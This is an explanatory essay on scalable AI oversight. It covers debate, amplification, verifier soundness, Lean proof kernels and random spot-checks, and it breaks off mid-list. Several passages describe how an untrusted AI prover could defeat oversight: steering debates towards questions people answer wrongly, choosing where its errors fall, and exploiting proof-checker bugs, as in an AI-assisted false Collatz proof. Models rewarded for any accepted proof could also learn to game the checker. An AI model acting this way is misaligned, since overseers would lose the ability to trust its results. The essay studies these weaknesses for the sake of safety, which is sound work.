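# Can AI oversight rely on heuristic steps that no human can check?

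## How oversight comes to depend on steps nobody can check

AI companies train their models partly on human judgement. A person compares two answers and marks the better one, and training shifts the model towards answers of that kind. This works while the person can tell which answer is better. When the model's work becomes too long or difficult for a person to judge, the company faces the problem of scalable oversight. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback even though human judges have limited skill and time. The overseer is the person, or the system acting for a person, who must decide whether to accept an AI's claims.

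People already have little time to check AI's work. Claude writes 80% of the code at Anthropic, the company that develops it, and a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (The Next Web, 2026). At OpenAI, a trained model reviews every internal pull request (a proposed change to a shared code base), according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025). Human review is optional on one team there, and AI agents do almost all of the reviewing, according to OpenAI's *harness engineering*.

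Skill is the harder limit on human checking. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) points out that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go and chess, can show its best move in a position, but only someone about as strong as AlphaZero can judge that move. Even when people have the skill, checking can take too much work. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts legal contracts. A single misplaced comma can cost millions, so somebody would have to read the whole document carefully to produce one training example.

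An overseer who can't check a system's work directly needs a protocol, which is a fixed procedure for getting a trustworthy answer from the system. The best-known proposals break one hard judgement into many easier ones.

### Amplification and debate

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification, in which a person answers a hard question with the help of many copies of an AI model. To compare two designs for a transit system, the person might ask the copies separate subquestions about cost, likely usage and risks, then weigh the subanswers. The human H and the copies of the model X form a team, written Amplify^H(X). Christiano and colleagues train X to predict the team's answers, put the improved X back into the team, and repeat. At first X answers at random and the team is no better than the person alone.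 Then X learns the easy answers, the person uses them to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers in turn. The scheme assumes that a person coordinating several copies does better than one copy alone. The experiments tested it on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a hand-written algorithm in the person's place. X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of example decompositions where the other model needed tens of millions of labelled examples. The experiments could not show whether people can break up messy real questions in this way.

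Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue about a question in short statements and a human judge picks the winner after looking at a small part of the dispute. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a billion and Bob says she is wrong. Alice must then give the count for each half of the range, and Bob must name a half where her count is false. After about thirty halvings they are arguing over a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime. If the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge who works in polynomial time can settle every question in PSPACE. Polynomial time grows no faster than some power of the question's length, and PSPACE is the large class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. With real systems, debate's success depends on whether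 lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. In their one experiment, a classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit went from 59.4% accuracy to 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing the pixels and the dishonest one had to commit to its lie in advance.

### Where the breaking-down stops

Neither scheme decomposes everything. In amplification, the person still has to combine the subanswers, and in debate, the judge still has to judge the last statement. *Intuition*, an essay on how far thinking can be split into parts, calls such acts cognitive "primitives" because a person gets the result without seeing how the brain computed it. The AI has primitives too, since Christiano and colleagues discard the decomposition after training and note that the finished model may have learned heuristics that treat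 a problem as a whole. They count this as an advantage because solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient. But it also means that the overseer may get a subanswer produced by a process no person could follow.

A game engine's trained network might give White a 70% chance of winning from some position. A novice who doubts the estimate can have two strong programs play the game out and see who wins, which is how debate would check it. But one game follows only one path through an enormous tree of possible moves. The result is good evidence about the position only if both sides played well, and the novice can't judge that either.

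A number theorist's estimate is harder to check. Asked how many primes of some rare form lie below a 100-digit bound, the number theorist may give a confident figure without a proof. Ramanujan's answers are the famous extreme of this. *Intuition* describes a similar case, in which a mathematician feels at once that a conjecture is true and finds a short proof two minutes later, so the proof can't have been the reason for the belief. For the prime count, repeatedly halving the range would still keep the judge's work small, at about 330 rounds, but the debaters would have to supply exact counts, which no known method could compute.

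The third example is a trained model's verdict that a code change is safe. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about a pull request could go well. The critic claims that a function returns a wrong value, the author traces through the function, and the critic disputes one call to a library. The judge then only has to look up which version of the library is running. This works when the critic has a fault to point to. But calling a change safe means claiming it has no faults, and if a reviewer finds none, the judge has nothing to look up. How much a reviewer finds also depends on its instructions. As Trębacz explained, a model told to list every possible issue catches more bugs but raises more false alarms, while one told to report only the serious bugs it is sure of misses more bugs.

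All three are heuristic steps, which are intermediate claims that somebody accepts based on a rule of thumb or a trained model's output, without a proof or a direct check. The engine and the code reviewer use learned heuristics, which come from training and may have grounds that can't be put into words.

A learned heuristic is still a computation, so in principle it can be broken down into steps simple enough for a person to check. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024) accept this in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, but argue that the resulting version may be far too long. If an AI's argument takes a million steps and each breaks down into a million human-sized ones, the checkable version has a trillion. The paper's own example is a problem whose human-checkable solution is about as long as a language model's entire training data, while the model has learned a shortcut that takes very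 little time. A faster or more patient overseer could check longer arguments, but some would still be too long.

### Provers, verifiers and oracles

Complexity theory has a vocabulary for weak parties who check strong ones. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, apply it to AI. The prover is the capable but untrusted party that makes a claim and argues for it. The verifier is the weaker party that follows a fixed procedure to accept or reject the claim. A protocol needs two properties:

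- Completeness: the verifier accepts a true claim, honestly argued, with high probability.
- Soundness: the verifier accepts a false claim only with small probability, whatever the prover does.

To be useful and safe, a verifier must be both complete (it accepts true claims) and sound (it rejects false ones), since it could achieve either property alone by accepting or rejecting everything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 definition for debate requires the verifier to accept true claims with probability at least c and false ones with probability at most s, where c is above one half and s is below it. Both limits must hold against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. The gap between c and s can be modest at first, because repeating the debate and taking a majority vote widens it. With s at one third, a majority vote over 101 independent runs accepts a false claim less than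 once in a thousand.

This mathematics models human judgement as an oracle, a source of answers that the parties can query but whose workings they can't inspect, because nobody has a formula for what a careful person would say. The number of questions the verifier puts to people is then a natural measure of how much human judgement it uses. But including an oracle also rules out some powerful tools. A 1992 theorem shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a fast verifier of any true PSPACE claim, but its proof rewrites the computation as polynomials and tests them at random points. A person couldn't answer questions about those points, and the theorem is false when the computation includes an oracle. This is a large part of why researchers turned to two competing provers.

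Guarantees of this kind are relative to the oracle's answers. If people give the same wrong answer to a question every time, asking again won't help, and even a sound protocol will produce the wrong result. To represent learned heuristics, Brown-Cohen and Irving add a second oracle that only the debaters can use. It answers everything the human oracle can, and also some queries to which the human oracle returns "I don't know"; these queries are the heuristic steps.

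### What "safely" means

Discussions of oversight easily confuse three questions: whether a heuristic step is true, whether the overseer can tell, and whether the overseer can bound how often steps of that kind are false. Suppose the engine rates a position as winning and the novice can't tell whether it is. The novice can still take a thousand positions the engine rates as winning, have it play them out against strong opponents, and count how many it fails to win. From that count the novice can bound the error rate, but the count doesn't explain any of the evaluations or guarantee that the next one is true. Such a count is harder for the number theorist to get, because nobody may ever learn the right answers, and the code reviewer discovers many of the failures only when a bug does damage.

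An overseer can't tell whether an individual heuristic step is correct, so safety has to rest on the error rate. Relying on such steps is safe when there is good reason to believe that false acceptances stay below some rate ε and the setting can tolerate errors at that rate. Buhl and colleagues make this kind of argument for an imagined AI research agent in an offline data centre that developers reset after each run, so a few wrong answers can do only limited harm. If one wrong answer could be catastrophic, no realistic ε is small enough without further protection.

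Soundness does not settle that rate by itself. It limits how often the verifier accepts a claim, given that the claim is false. The overseer also cares how many of the accepted claims are false, and that depends on the fraction π of false claims among those the prover submits:

false share of accepted claims = sπ / (sπ + c(1 − π))

Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of false claims (s = 0.05) and 90% of true ones (c = 0.9). If a tenth of the prover's claims are false, about 0.6% of the accepted claims will be false. If nine tenths are false, a third of the accepted claims will be false. An untrusted prover chooses what share of its claims are false, so it can raise the error rate among the accepted ones.

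The AI may also choose where the errors fall. An average-case bound holds for questions drawn from some fixed distribution, whereas a worst-case bound holds even against a prover that looks for errors and steers towards them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) assumes that people answer at most an ε-fraction of questions wrongly, then asks which questions the fraction refers to. If people err on 1% of a million ordinary questions, they answer ten thousand wrongly. Debaters trained to win may ask the judge questions almost entirely from those ten thousand, and the judge would then get nearly all of them wrong. *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment researchers, also raises the worry that an advanced model might control which cases fail, whereas guarantees in learning theory typically give a success rate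 of 1 − ε with the failures scattered at random.

Measurements of today's reviewers describe average-case performance. *The 80% Threshold* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that in a retrospective analysis by Anthropic, automated review caught about a third of past production bugs. Those bugs were probably harder to catch than most, since they had all reached production. But the figure does not measure how well the reviewer would do against an author who had studied its blind spots.

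Theoretical guarantees also differ in how strong an opponent they allow. Chen and colleagues distinguish soundness against any prover from soundness against provers that run in polynomial time, which is easier to achieve and relies on cryptography. The 2025 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues allows a dishonest prover but guarantees the honest side a win only on average over a distribution of questions. A bound is also only as credible as the evidence for ε, the assumed rate of human error. In the comments on Irving's post, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, asked how experiments could verify ε when many of the questions have no known answers. The replies suggested spending more effort on a sample of questions to get better answers, or raising ε until the system stops being useful and then lowering it slightly. The second suggestion chooses ε to keep the system useful and gives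 no evidence that people err that rarely.

### Grounds for accepting an unchecked step

Researchers have proposed several grounds on which an overseer might accept a heuristic step:

- A theorem prover can search by any intuition it likes, provided that a small trusted program then checks every inference in the finished proof.
- The overseer can check a few steps chosen at random, if the conclusion would survive a small fraction of wrong ones.
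- A second AI can attack the argument in a debate, though an obfuscated argument contains a fatal error that neither side can find.
- The heuristic may have a track record on earlier cases whose answers eventually came out.
- A program can turn a heuristic argument, which fills its gaps with defaults such as the presumption of independence, into a numerical estimate, and UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists making such arguments machine-checkable as an open problem.
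- For claims about a neural network, a mechanistic estimate deduces the network's behaviour from its weights, without assuming that unseen inputs resemble the sampled ones.
- A trained model can judge in the human's place, which replaces trust in one learned heuristic with trust in another.

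## Theorem provers: untrusted search with a trusted checker

A proof assistant is a program that checks a formal mathematical proof one inference at a time. Lean, the one that appears most often in recent AI mathematics, checks the finished proof with a small trusted program called the kernel. An overseer who trusts the kernel can accept the result without trusting or understanding the neural network that found the proof.

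### From a guess to a checked proof

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether 8051 is composite, that is, whether it is the product of two whole numbers greater than 1. In Lean, the claim and its proof take two lines:

```
theorem composite : ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 8051 :=
  ⟨83, 97, by decide, by decide, by decide⟩
```

The first line is the statement that there are natural numbers a and b, both greater than 1, whose product is 8051. The second line is the proof, which gives 83 and 97 as a and b, then calls `decide` three times to establish that 1 < 83, 1 < 97 and 83 × 97 = 8051. `decide` is a tactic, a program that builds part of a proof. It works by computing whether a claim is true.

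Finding the two numbers is the part that takes insight. A person might notice that 8051 is 90² − 7², which factors as (90 − 7)(90 + 7). A neural network might produce 83 and 97 for no reason anyone could put into words. Either way, Lean assembles the numbers and the three small derivations into a proof term, a single expression in its core language. Every statement in this language is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type "natural number". Checking a proof therefore means checking an object's type. The manual of Rocq, another proof assistant, likewise describes its kernel as a type checker for proof terms. Lean's kernel works out the type of the term, which includes multiplying 83 by 97, and accepts the theorem because the type matches the statement.

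Now suppose the network guesses 83 and 96. Their product is 7968, so `decide` reports that the equation is false and the proof fails. If `decide` had a bug and produced a term anyway, the kernel would redo the multiplication and reject the term. Lecture notes from MIT therefore call tactics, automation and code from language models "untrusted search". *What is the kernel?*, part of a guide to writing a Lean checker, gives the general principle, known as the de Bruijn criterion, that people who trust the kernel can ignore bugs in the search if the proof assistant turns every proof into a term in a small core language.

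Harder theorems need a longer search. The model proposes a tactic, Lean applies it and returns either an error or the remaining goals, and the model continues from there, often along many branches. Bad heuristics waste computing time and can leave a true theorem unproved, so the method gives up some completeness. The method's soundness doesn't depend on the prover. If the kernel never accepts a false theorem, s is 0 in the formula for the false share of accepted claims, so that share is 0 even when almost every claim the prover submits is false.

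### The Kepler conjecture

One famous use of this design began with a proof that referees could not finish checking. In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that combined a long text with large computer calculations. Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that twelve referees worked on it for years and then quit from exhaustion.

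*A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) quotes mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias's account of the review of an earlier proof. The referees tested many specific assertions, found them "essentially correct in every case" and formed "a strong degree of conviction" that the approach was right. The full proof appeared nearly eight years after submission, without complete certification from the referees.

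Hales responded with Flyspeck, a project to write the whole proof in a form that proof assistants could check. It finished in 2014, after about 20 work-years and half a million lines of proof script. Most of it used the proof assistant HOL Light, whose kernel has ten rules of inference and a few hundred lines of code.

One part of Flyspeck shows how cheap a check can be when the search supplies the right evidence. To rule out a possible counterexample, the team had to show that a list of inequalities has no solution. Hales and colleagues give a small example:

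x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, x + y ≤ 6, 5 ≤ x ≤ 10, 0 ≤ y ≤ 10

An ordinary optimisation program, which may give imprecise answers, searched for a multiplier for each inequality. A second program adjusted the multipliers until x and y cancelled exactly. Multiplying the inequalities by these numbers and adding the results gives 0 ≤ −0.2974, which is impossible, so the list has no solution. HOL Light only had to do the sum, and nobody had to trust either program, because wrong multipliers would have failed to give a contradiction. HOL Light could check all 43,078 lists in about 15 hours. Other parts took far more computing time, including about 5,000 processor-hours for several hundred nonlinear inequalities, because HOL Light carried out all the arithmetic by logical inference.

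The team corrected hundreds of small errors along the way. The most significant error was in the original proof of the "main estimate", the most technically demanding part of the text. The referees were right about the theorem, but their checks of individual assertions had missed errors in the argument. Because the team reworked the proof so heavily, they don't claim to have shown that the 1998 version is free of errors.

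People still had to confirm that the formal theorem means what Kepler meant. The theorem states that for every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a constant c such that a sphere of any radius r ≥ 1 contains at most πr³/√18 + cr² of their centres. A reader has to recognise this as a claim about density and see that the second term becomes negligible relative to the first as r grows. The team had also proved one large classification in a different proof assistant, Isabelle, and translated its statement into HOL Light by hand, a step Hales calls "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project".

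### What the overseer still has to trust

Hales and colleagues thought HOL Light extremely unlikely to produce a false theorem unless, for instance, a user deliberately hacked it. An AI prover may be such a user. The reference manual for Lean puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead, and sets out a series of increasingly strict checks:

| Check | Problems it catches | Problems that remain |
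|---|---|---|
| Tick marks in the editor | An unfinished proof of the theorem itself; honest bugs in tactics | Gaps or extra axioms in the results it relies on |
| List of axioms | Gaps and extra axioms anywhere in the proof | Programs that bypass the normal route to the kernel |
| lean4checker, which replays the stored proof through the kernel | Simple bypasses of that kind | Corrupted proof files; code that takes over the user's computer |
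| comparator, which builds the proof in a sandbox and compares its statement with a trusted copy | Actively malicious proofs; with a second kernel, bugs that only one of the two has | A bug in every kernel at once; an insecure sandbox; a wrong trusted statement |

The list of axioms matters because a single false axiom can be used to prove anything. Authors use the keyword `sorry` to make Lean accept a claim provisionally, and the tick marks appear even when a proof relies on an earlier result that depends on `sorry`. The list shows this dependence, since an ordinary proof uses only three standard axioms. It also shows when a proof uses native evaluation, in which compiled code computes whether a claim is true and Lean accepts the answer as an axiom. This can be much faster than computing in the kernel, but the overseer must then trust the compiler and every optimised replacement function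 that the calculation uses. Lean users in the *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) note that a cheat can easily prove false statements this way. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, doesn't allow native evaluation.

The kernel also uses an outside library for arithmetic such as 83 × 97, because this is faster than deriving the answer from the axioms for natural numbers. Mario Carneiro, who develops an independent Lean kernel called lean4lean, said in another thread of the *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) that the growing list of such built-in operations had introduced two soundness bugs.

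More serious bugs became public in July 2026. On 22 July, Lean (2026) released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, but that bug did not affect comparator. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which states that if you start from any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. According to the developers' account, quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel failed to check one kind of expression inside certain data type definitions, and the false proof hid a malformed expression there. Lean (2026) warned that a proof could exploit this bug even under comparator.

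A second kernel should have caught the malformed expression. The main independent one, nanoda, did check that spot, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug, and the false proof exploited both kernels' bugs. lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for these data types is a port of the official code. Slides from Lean (2026) list several independent kernels and note that disagreements between them expose bugs. The Collatz case supports using several kernels, since the false proof needed two separate bugs and failed against an up-to-date nanoda. It also shows that a prover can look for a combination of bugs that gets past every checker in use. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too.

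Faults outside the kernel can also mislead people. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows the editor's tick marks beside a nonsensical proof of that theorem. The security company had exploited a fault in the function Lean uses to cut up strings.

Two formal-methods practitioners have bet $256 on whether experts would notice a subtler cheat. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Max bets that within a year a flawed AI-generated proof will pass comparator and survive at least 48 hours of discussion among experienced Lean programmers. His main reason is that AI companies can reward a model for every proof that Lean accepts, which gives the model the same reward for exploiting a bug as for doing the mathematics. Thomas, who writes and reviews code that extends Lean, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks the experts would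 catch the flawed proof. They can examine a suspicious proof in many ways, and an exploit would have to look normal in all of them. For example, when someone writes the malformed definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel.

The Collatz episode supports Thomas's position, since everyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could find the trick. But Kumar published the proof partly as a stunt to launch his company. Thomas himself worries more about exploits buried in very large proofs, and AI systems now write proofs of that size.

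### Proving the wrong theorem

Even a perfect kernel only checks that a proof establishes the statement it comes with. Suppose the overseer had left out the conditions 1 < a and 1 < b in the example above. The prover could then return 1 × 8051, and the kernel would accept it. The theorem would be true but useless, because every prime can also be written as 1 times itself. Improving the kernel wouldn't help, since the proof contains no error. A prover that looks for the easiest proof will tend to find such loopholes.

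Definitions create the same risk less visibly. Lean lets authors invent notation, so a familiar symbol in a theorem may not have its familiar meaning. Because the overseer writes the trusted copy of the statement, comparator stops a prover from changing it unnoticed, but the overseer still has to write it correctly. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that a full cryptographic protocol can require people to audit a thousand lines of Lean, though the company still found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand. Max and Thomas recommend treating each new definition as suspiciously as mathematicians would treat a new axiom.

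### Machine-checked proofs in 2026

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture shows how a certificate and human understanding can support each other. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson and his colleague Andris Ambainis posed it in the late 2000s. It says that if a polynomial in yes-or-no variables always stays between 0 and 1 and varies appreciably, then some single variable has an appreciable influence on it, however many variables there are. If the conjecture is true, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

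In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a 19-page proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Aaronson wrote in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that it looked "very approachable and clear", but it turned out to be wrong. In 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the conjecture with a research system that ran a non-public Anthropic model. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof on the third day, Lean accepted it, and the system then improved the result twice.

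Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says that he hasn't yet understood the proof but believes it because it has a Lean certificate and because human experts have gone over it and understood it. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford have already written an exposition. The two checks guard against different mistakes. The certificate rules out the kind of hidden gap that can survive in a clear 19-page paper. Experts who can follow the argument would probably notice if it relied on a bug in Lean or proved something other than the conjecture.

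Most recent AI proofs don't yet have this second support. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October 2026, some had Lean certificates and others did not, and hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs. Their length makes this harder to fix. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem by writing 13 million lines of Lean, with 29,500 intermediate theorems, over 11 days. In November, Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic models had produced a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture with deep consequences for prime numbers. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof takes 17.4 million lines of Lean. Someone who read one line a second for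 eight hours a day would need about 600 days to read it. For proofs of this size, confidence rests on the kernels and on the statement and its definitions, which are short enough for people to read.

Software is closer to what overseers usually need to judge. Anthropic and its partner Theorem report in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude's theorems cover every input up to a size limit, while a fuzz test tries only some of them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq. Claude also found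 and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a buffer.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems apply to 239 specified entry points, inputs under 64 MB, and a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. This is a narrower claim than that the libraries are secure. The theorems don't cover applications that call a library in some other way, or the same library on most laptops and phones, which use other processors and so run different compiled code.

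A program can also exit normally with a wrong answer. A decompression library that always returned an empty file would satisfy a theorem that it never crashes. Ruling out wrong answers requires a formal description of the correct output, which exists for some software. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that zlib, the compression code in the Linux kernel, follows its published specification.

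### When an overseer can copy this design

The design needs a formal statement that the overseer can read and agree with, and a certificate that a simple program can check with a reasonable amount of computation. Flyspeck's multipliers are a good certificate because adding up inequalities is far easier than finding the right multipliers.

Other claims can be stated formally but have no practical certificate. "White can force a win from this position" is a precise claim about chess, but a certificate would have to give White's answer to every possible line of play by Black, and in most positions that would be far too long to write down. Similarly, a heuristic may closely estimate the number theorist's count of rare primes below a 100-digit bound, but nobody knows a short proof of the exact figure.

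For a code change, even stating what to prove is difficult. "This change is safe" has no formal meaning until somebody decides which failures count, on which inputs and on which machines. Anthropic could prove its theorems because the fuzz tests already provided workable answers to those questions.

Claims about an AI's conduct or the quality of its research usually have neither a formal statement nor a certificate. No one has a formal definition of deception that fits every conversation a model might have, and whether an experiment was worth running depends on what other experiments would have found. A trained model can grade such claims, as it can grade a proof written in ordinary prose, but its verdict is itself a learned judgement.

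Instead of the claim that an agent's program is safe, an overseer can sometimes use a narrower one, such as that the program can't open a network connection. The kernel can certify that claim, but the inference from "no network connection" to "safe" remains a heuristic step. Flyspeck also had one link that no kernel checked, but two people could compare the Isabelle and HOL Light statements line by line, which nobody can do with "no network connection" and "safe".

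## Random spot-checks of an argument's steps

Many arguments have no certificate that a kernel could check, but an overseer can still check some of their steps. The referees of the Kepler proof partly did this, testing many specific assertions and finding them essentially correct. How much such a sample reveals depends on how many steps must be wrong to make the conclusion wrong.

### How many checks are enough

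Suppose a company receives 10,000 complaints and has an AI label each one "billing" or "other". The AI labels 5,500 as billing and concludes that most complaints are about billing. Each label is a heuristic step. A person could check any one label by reading the complaint, but doesn't have time to read them all.

If the conclusion is false, at most 5,000 complaints are really about billing, so at least 500 of the labels, or 5%, are wrong. If the overseer checks one label at random, the chance of finding no error is therefore at most 95%. With 90 independent picks, the chance of finding no error is at most 0.95^90, which is just under 1%.

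The same reasoning works for any argument. If a false conclusion requires at least a fraction ε of the steps to be wrong, and the overseer checks k steps chosen independently at random, then

probability that every check misses ≤ (1 − ε)^k ≤ e^(−εk)

About ln(1/δ)/ε checks are enough to bring this probability below δ. At ε = 5%, 270 checks bring it below one in a million. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the argument's length, so 90 checks would still keep the probability below 1% if the AI had labelled ten million complaints in the same proportions.

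The bound also holds when an untrusted AI chooses which labels to get wrong, because it has to choose before it knows which ones the overseer will check. The guarantee therefore covers the worst case, unlike an error rate measured on ordinary cases.

The overseer could instead ignore the labels and estimate the share of billing complaints from a random sample. The overseer would need a sample of about 2,200 complaints to tell 55% from 50% with a 1% risk of error in each direction. Checking the AI's labels takes far fewer because a single wrong label is enough to reject its claim.

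That strictness reduces completeness. If the AI gets 1% of the labels wrong, its conclusion is still true, but an overseer who makes 90 checks would find at least one error, and so reject the conclusion, about 60% of the time. An overseer who makes 300 checks and tolerates up to six errors would accept this conclusion about 97% of the time, and a false one less than 1% of the time.

Spot-checks reduce the number of steps that somebody has to judge, but the formula assumes that people judge the sampled steps correctly. If an expert needs a day to judge one step reliably, checking 90 steps is feasible but checking 10,000 is not. Sampling doesn't help if nobody can judge a step, however long they spend on it.

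### Arguments that one wrong step can ruin

Suppose the AI also marks whether each complaint reports an injury, and concludes that none does. One wrong mark makes this conclusion false. If exactly one of ℓ steps is wrong and the overseer checks k different steps, the chance of finding the error is k/ℓ. Checking 90 of the 10,000 marks would find it 0.9% of the time. To find it 99% of the time, the overseer would have to check 99% of the marks, so the number of checks needed grows in proportion to the length of the argument.

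In most mathematical proofs, a single gap can leave the theorem unproved, so the long run of correct assertions that the Kepler referees found was weak evidence that the proof had no gaps. Spot-checks are also weak evidence that a code change is safe, because one bad line among thousands can make it unsafe. Arguments with many layers vary widely in how easily a few hidden errors can flip their conclusions, which researchers measure with a number called fractional block sensitivity.

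### Spreading one error across many checks

For some computations, a test can make a single error show up almost everywhere. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a simple one in the 1970s. Suppose somebody claims that multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. If only one of C's million entries is wrong, checking a few entries at random will almost certainly miss it.

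In Freivalds' test, the verifier picks a random list r of a thousand zeros and ones. The verifier multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the final product with C multiplied by r. This takes about three million multiplications, while computing AB by the schoolbook method takes a billion. If C is correct, the two results always agree.

Suppose the entry in row i and column j of C is wrong. Take any two lists that differ only in position j. Switching that position between 0 and 1 changes the gap between the two results in row i, so the gap can't be zero for both lists. At least half of all possible lists therefore expose the error. A wrong table passes twenty random checks less than once in a million times.

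Interactive proofs apply this idea to much harder claims by letting the verifier ask the prover random questions over several rounds. The proof of IP = PSPACE, the 1992 theorem about a single untrusted prover, turns logic into arithmetic by replacing "x and y" with xy, and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas agree with ordinary logic when x and y are 0 or 1, but are also defined for all other numbers. Two different polynomials of degree d in one variable agree at no more than d points, so a false claim about a polynomial fails at nearly every point of a large enough range.

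In a probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, the prover writes out the argument in a special encoding. A theorem from the 1990s shows that any conventional proof can take this form with at most a polynomial increase in length. A verifier who reads a small, fixed number of randomly chosen bits catches a false claim at least half the time. The encoding ensures that any attempted proof of a false claim has errors in many places, even if the original argument had only one wrong step.

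### Why these methods fail with an oracle

Encoding a computation in this way requires its code. Suppose that in one step a person judges whether a contract clause is fair to a tenant, and the clause is described by a string of zeros and ones. The polynomial test would require the person's answer for a string in which one of those digits is 7. No clause matches that description, and if the person made up an answer, nothing would ensure that it fit the same polynomial as the other answers.

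In complexity theory, a result relativizes if it stays true when the prover and the verifier can both query the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem don't relativize, but debate does, because the judge settles the last statement by querying the oracle directly. Chen and colleagues quote the UK AISI alignment team's view that an interactive proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

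A better encoding cannot solve the problem in general. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved this for a random oracle, which answers every new query at random, in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*. They showed that for some computations that take t steps, no protocol lets the verifier use substantially fewer than t queries.

A simple example shows the main idea of the proof. Suppose a prover correctly claims that an even number of a million yes-or-no questions have the answer "yes". If the answer to one question, picked at random, is changed, the claim becomes false. A cheating prover can still behave exactly as an honest prover would have before the change, by pretending that the answer is the same. A verifier who asks the oracle a thousand of the questions has about a 0.1% chance of asking the changed one. Otherwise the verifier sees the same thing as when the claim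 was true and had to be accepted, and so accepts the false claim.

The argument applies to protocols with many rounds of questions. It also applies when the cheating prover has limited computing power, since cheating takes no more work than honest proving. Cryptography alone therefore can't remove the limit. A protocol with one prover has to assume something more about the computation or the oracle.

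### One prover and a robust computation

Chen and colleagues mainly restrict the computation. They model it as an oracle circuit, a network of "and", "or" and "not" gates plus gates that send a question to the oracle and pass on its answer. The circuit is ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong.

Under this definition, if a wrong answer changes a later question, a correct answer to the new question doesn't count as another error. The output therefore has to survive both the wrong answers and all their knock-on effects. Suppose the first question in an AI's contract review is which country's law applies, and every later question depends on the answer. One mistake there can ruin the review even if every other answer is correct, so the review isn't robust, however many questions it includes.

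The prover must also commit to its answers before the verifier samples them. Otherwise, in the billing example, an AI could claim that most complaints are about billing without labelling any of them. Whenever the overseer asked about a complaint, the AI could read it then and label it correctly. The AI would pass every check even if the correct labels did not support its conclusion.

A cheap way to commit uses a hash function, a program that turns any data into a short fingerprint in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint. The prover fingerprints its answers, then fingerprints pairs of fingerprints, and so on until a single one, the root, is left. Later it can reveal one answer along with the few fingerprints that connect it to the root. For ten million answers, that is 24 fingerprints. The most economical protocol for robust circuits uses such a tree:

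1. The prover runs the whole computation, records every question to the oracle with its answer, and sends the verifier the root.
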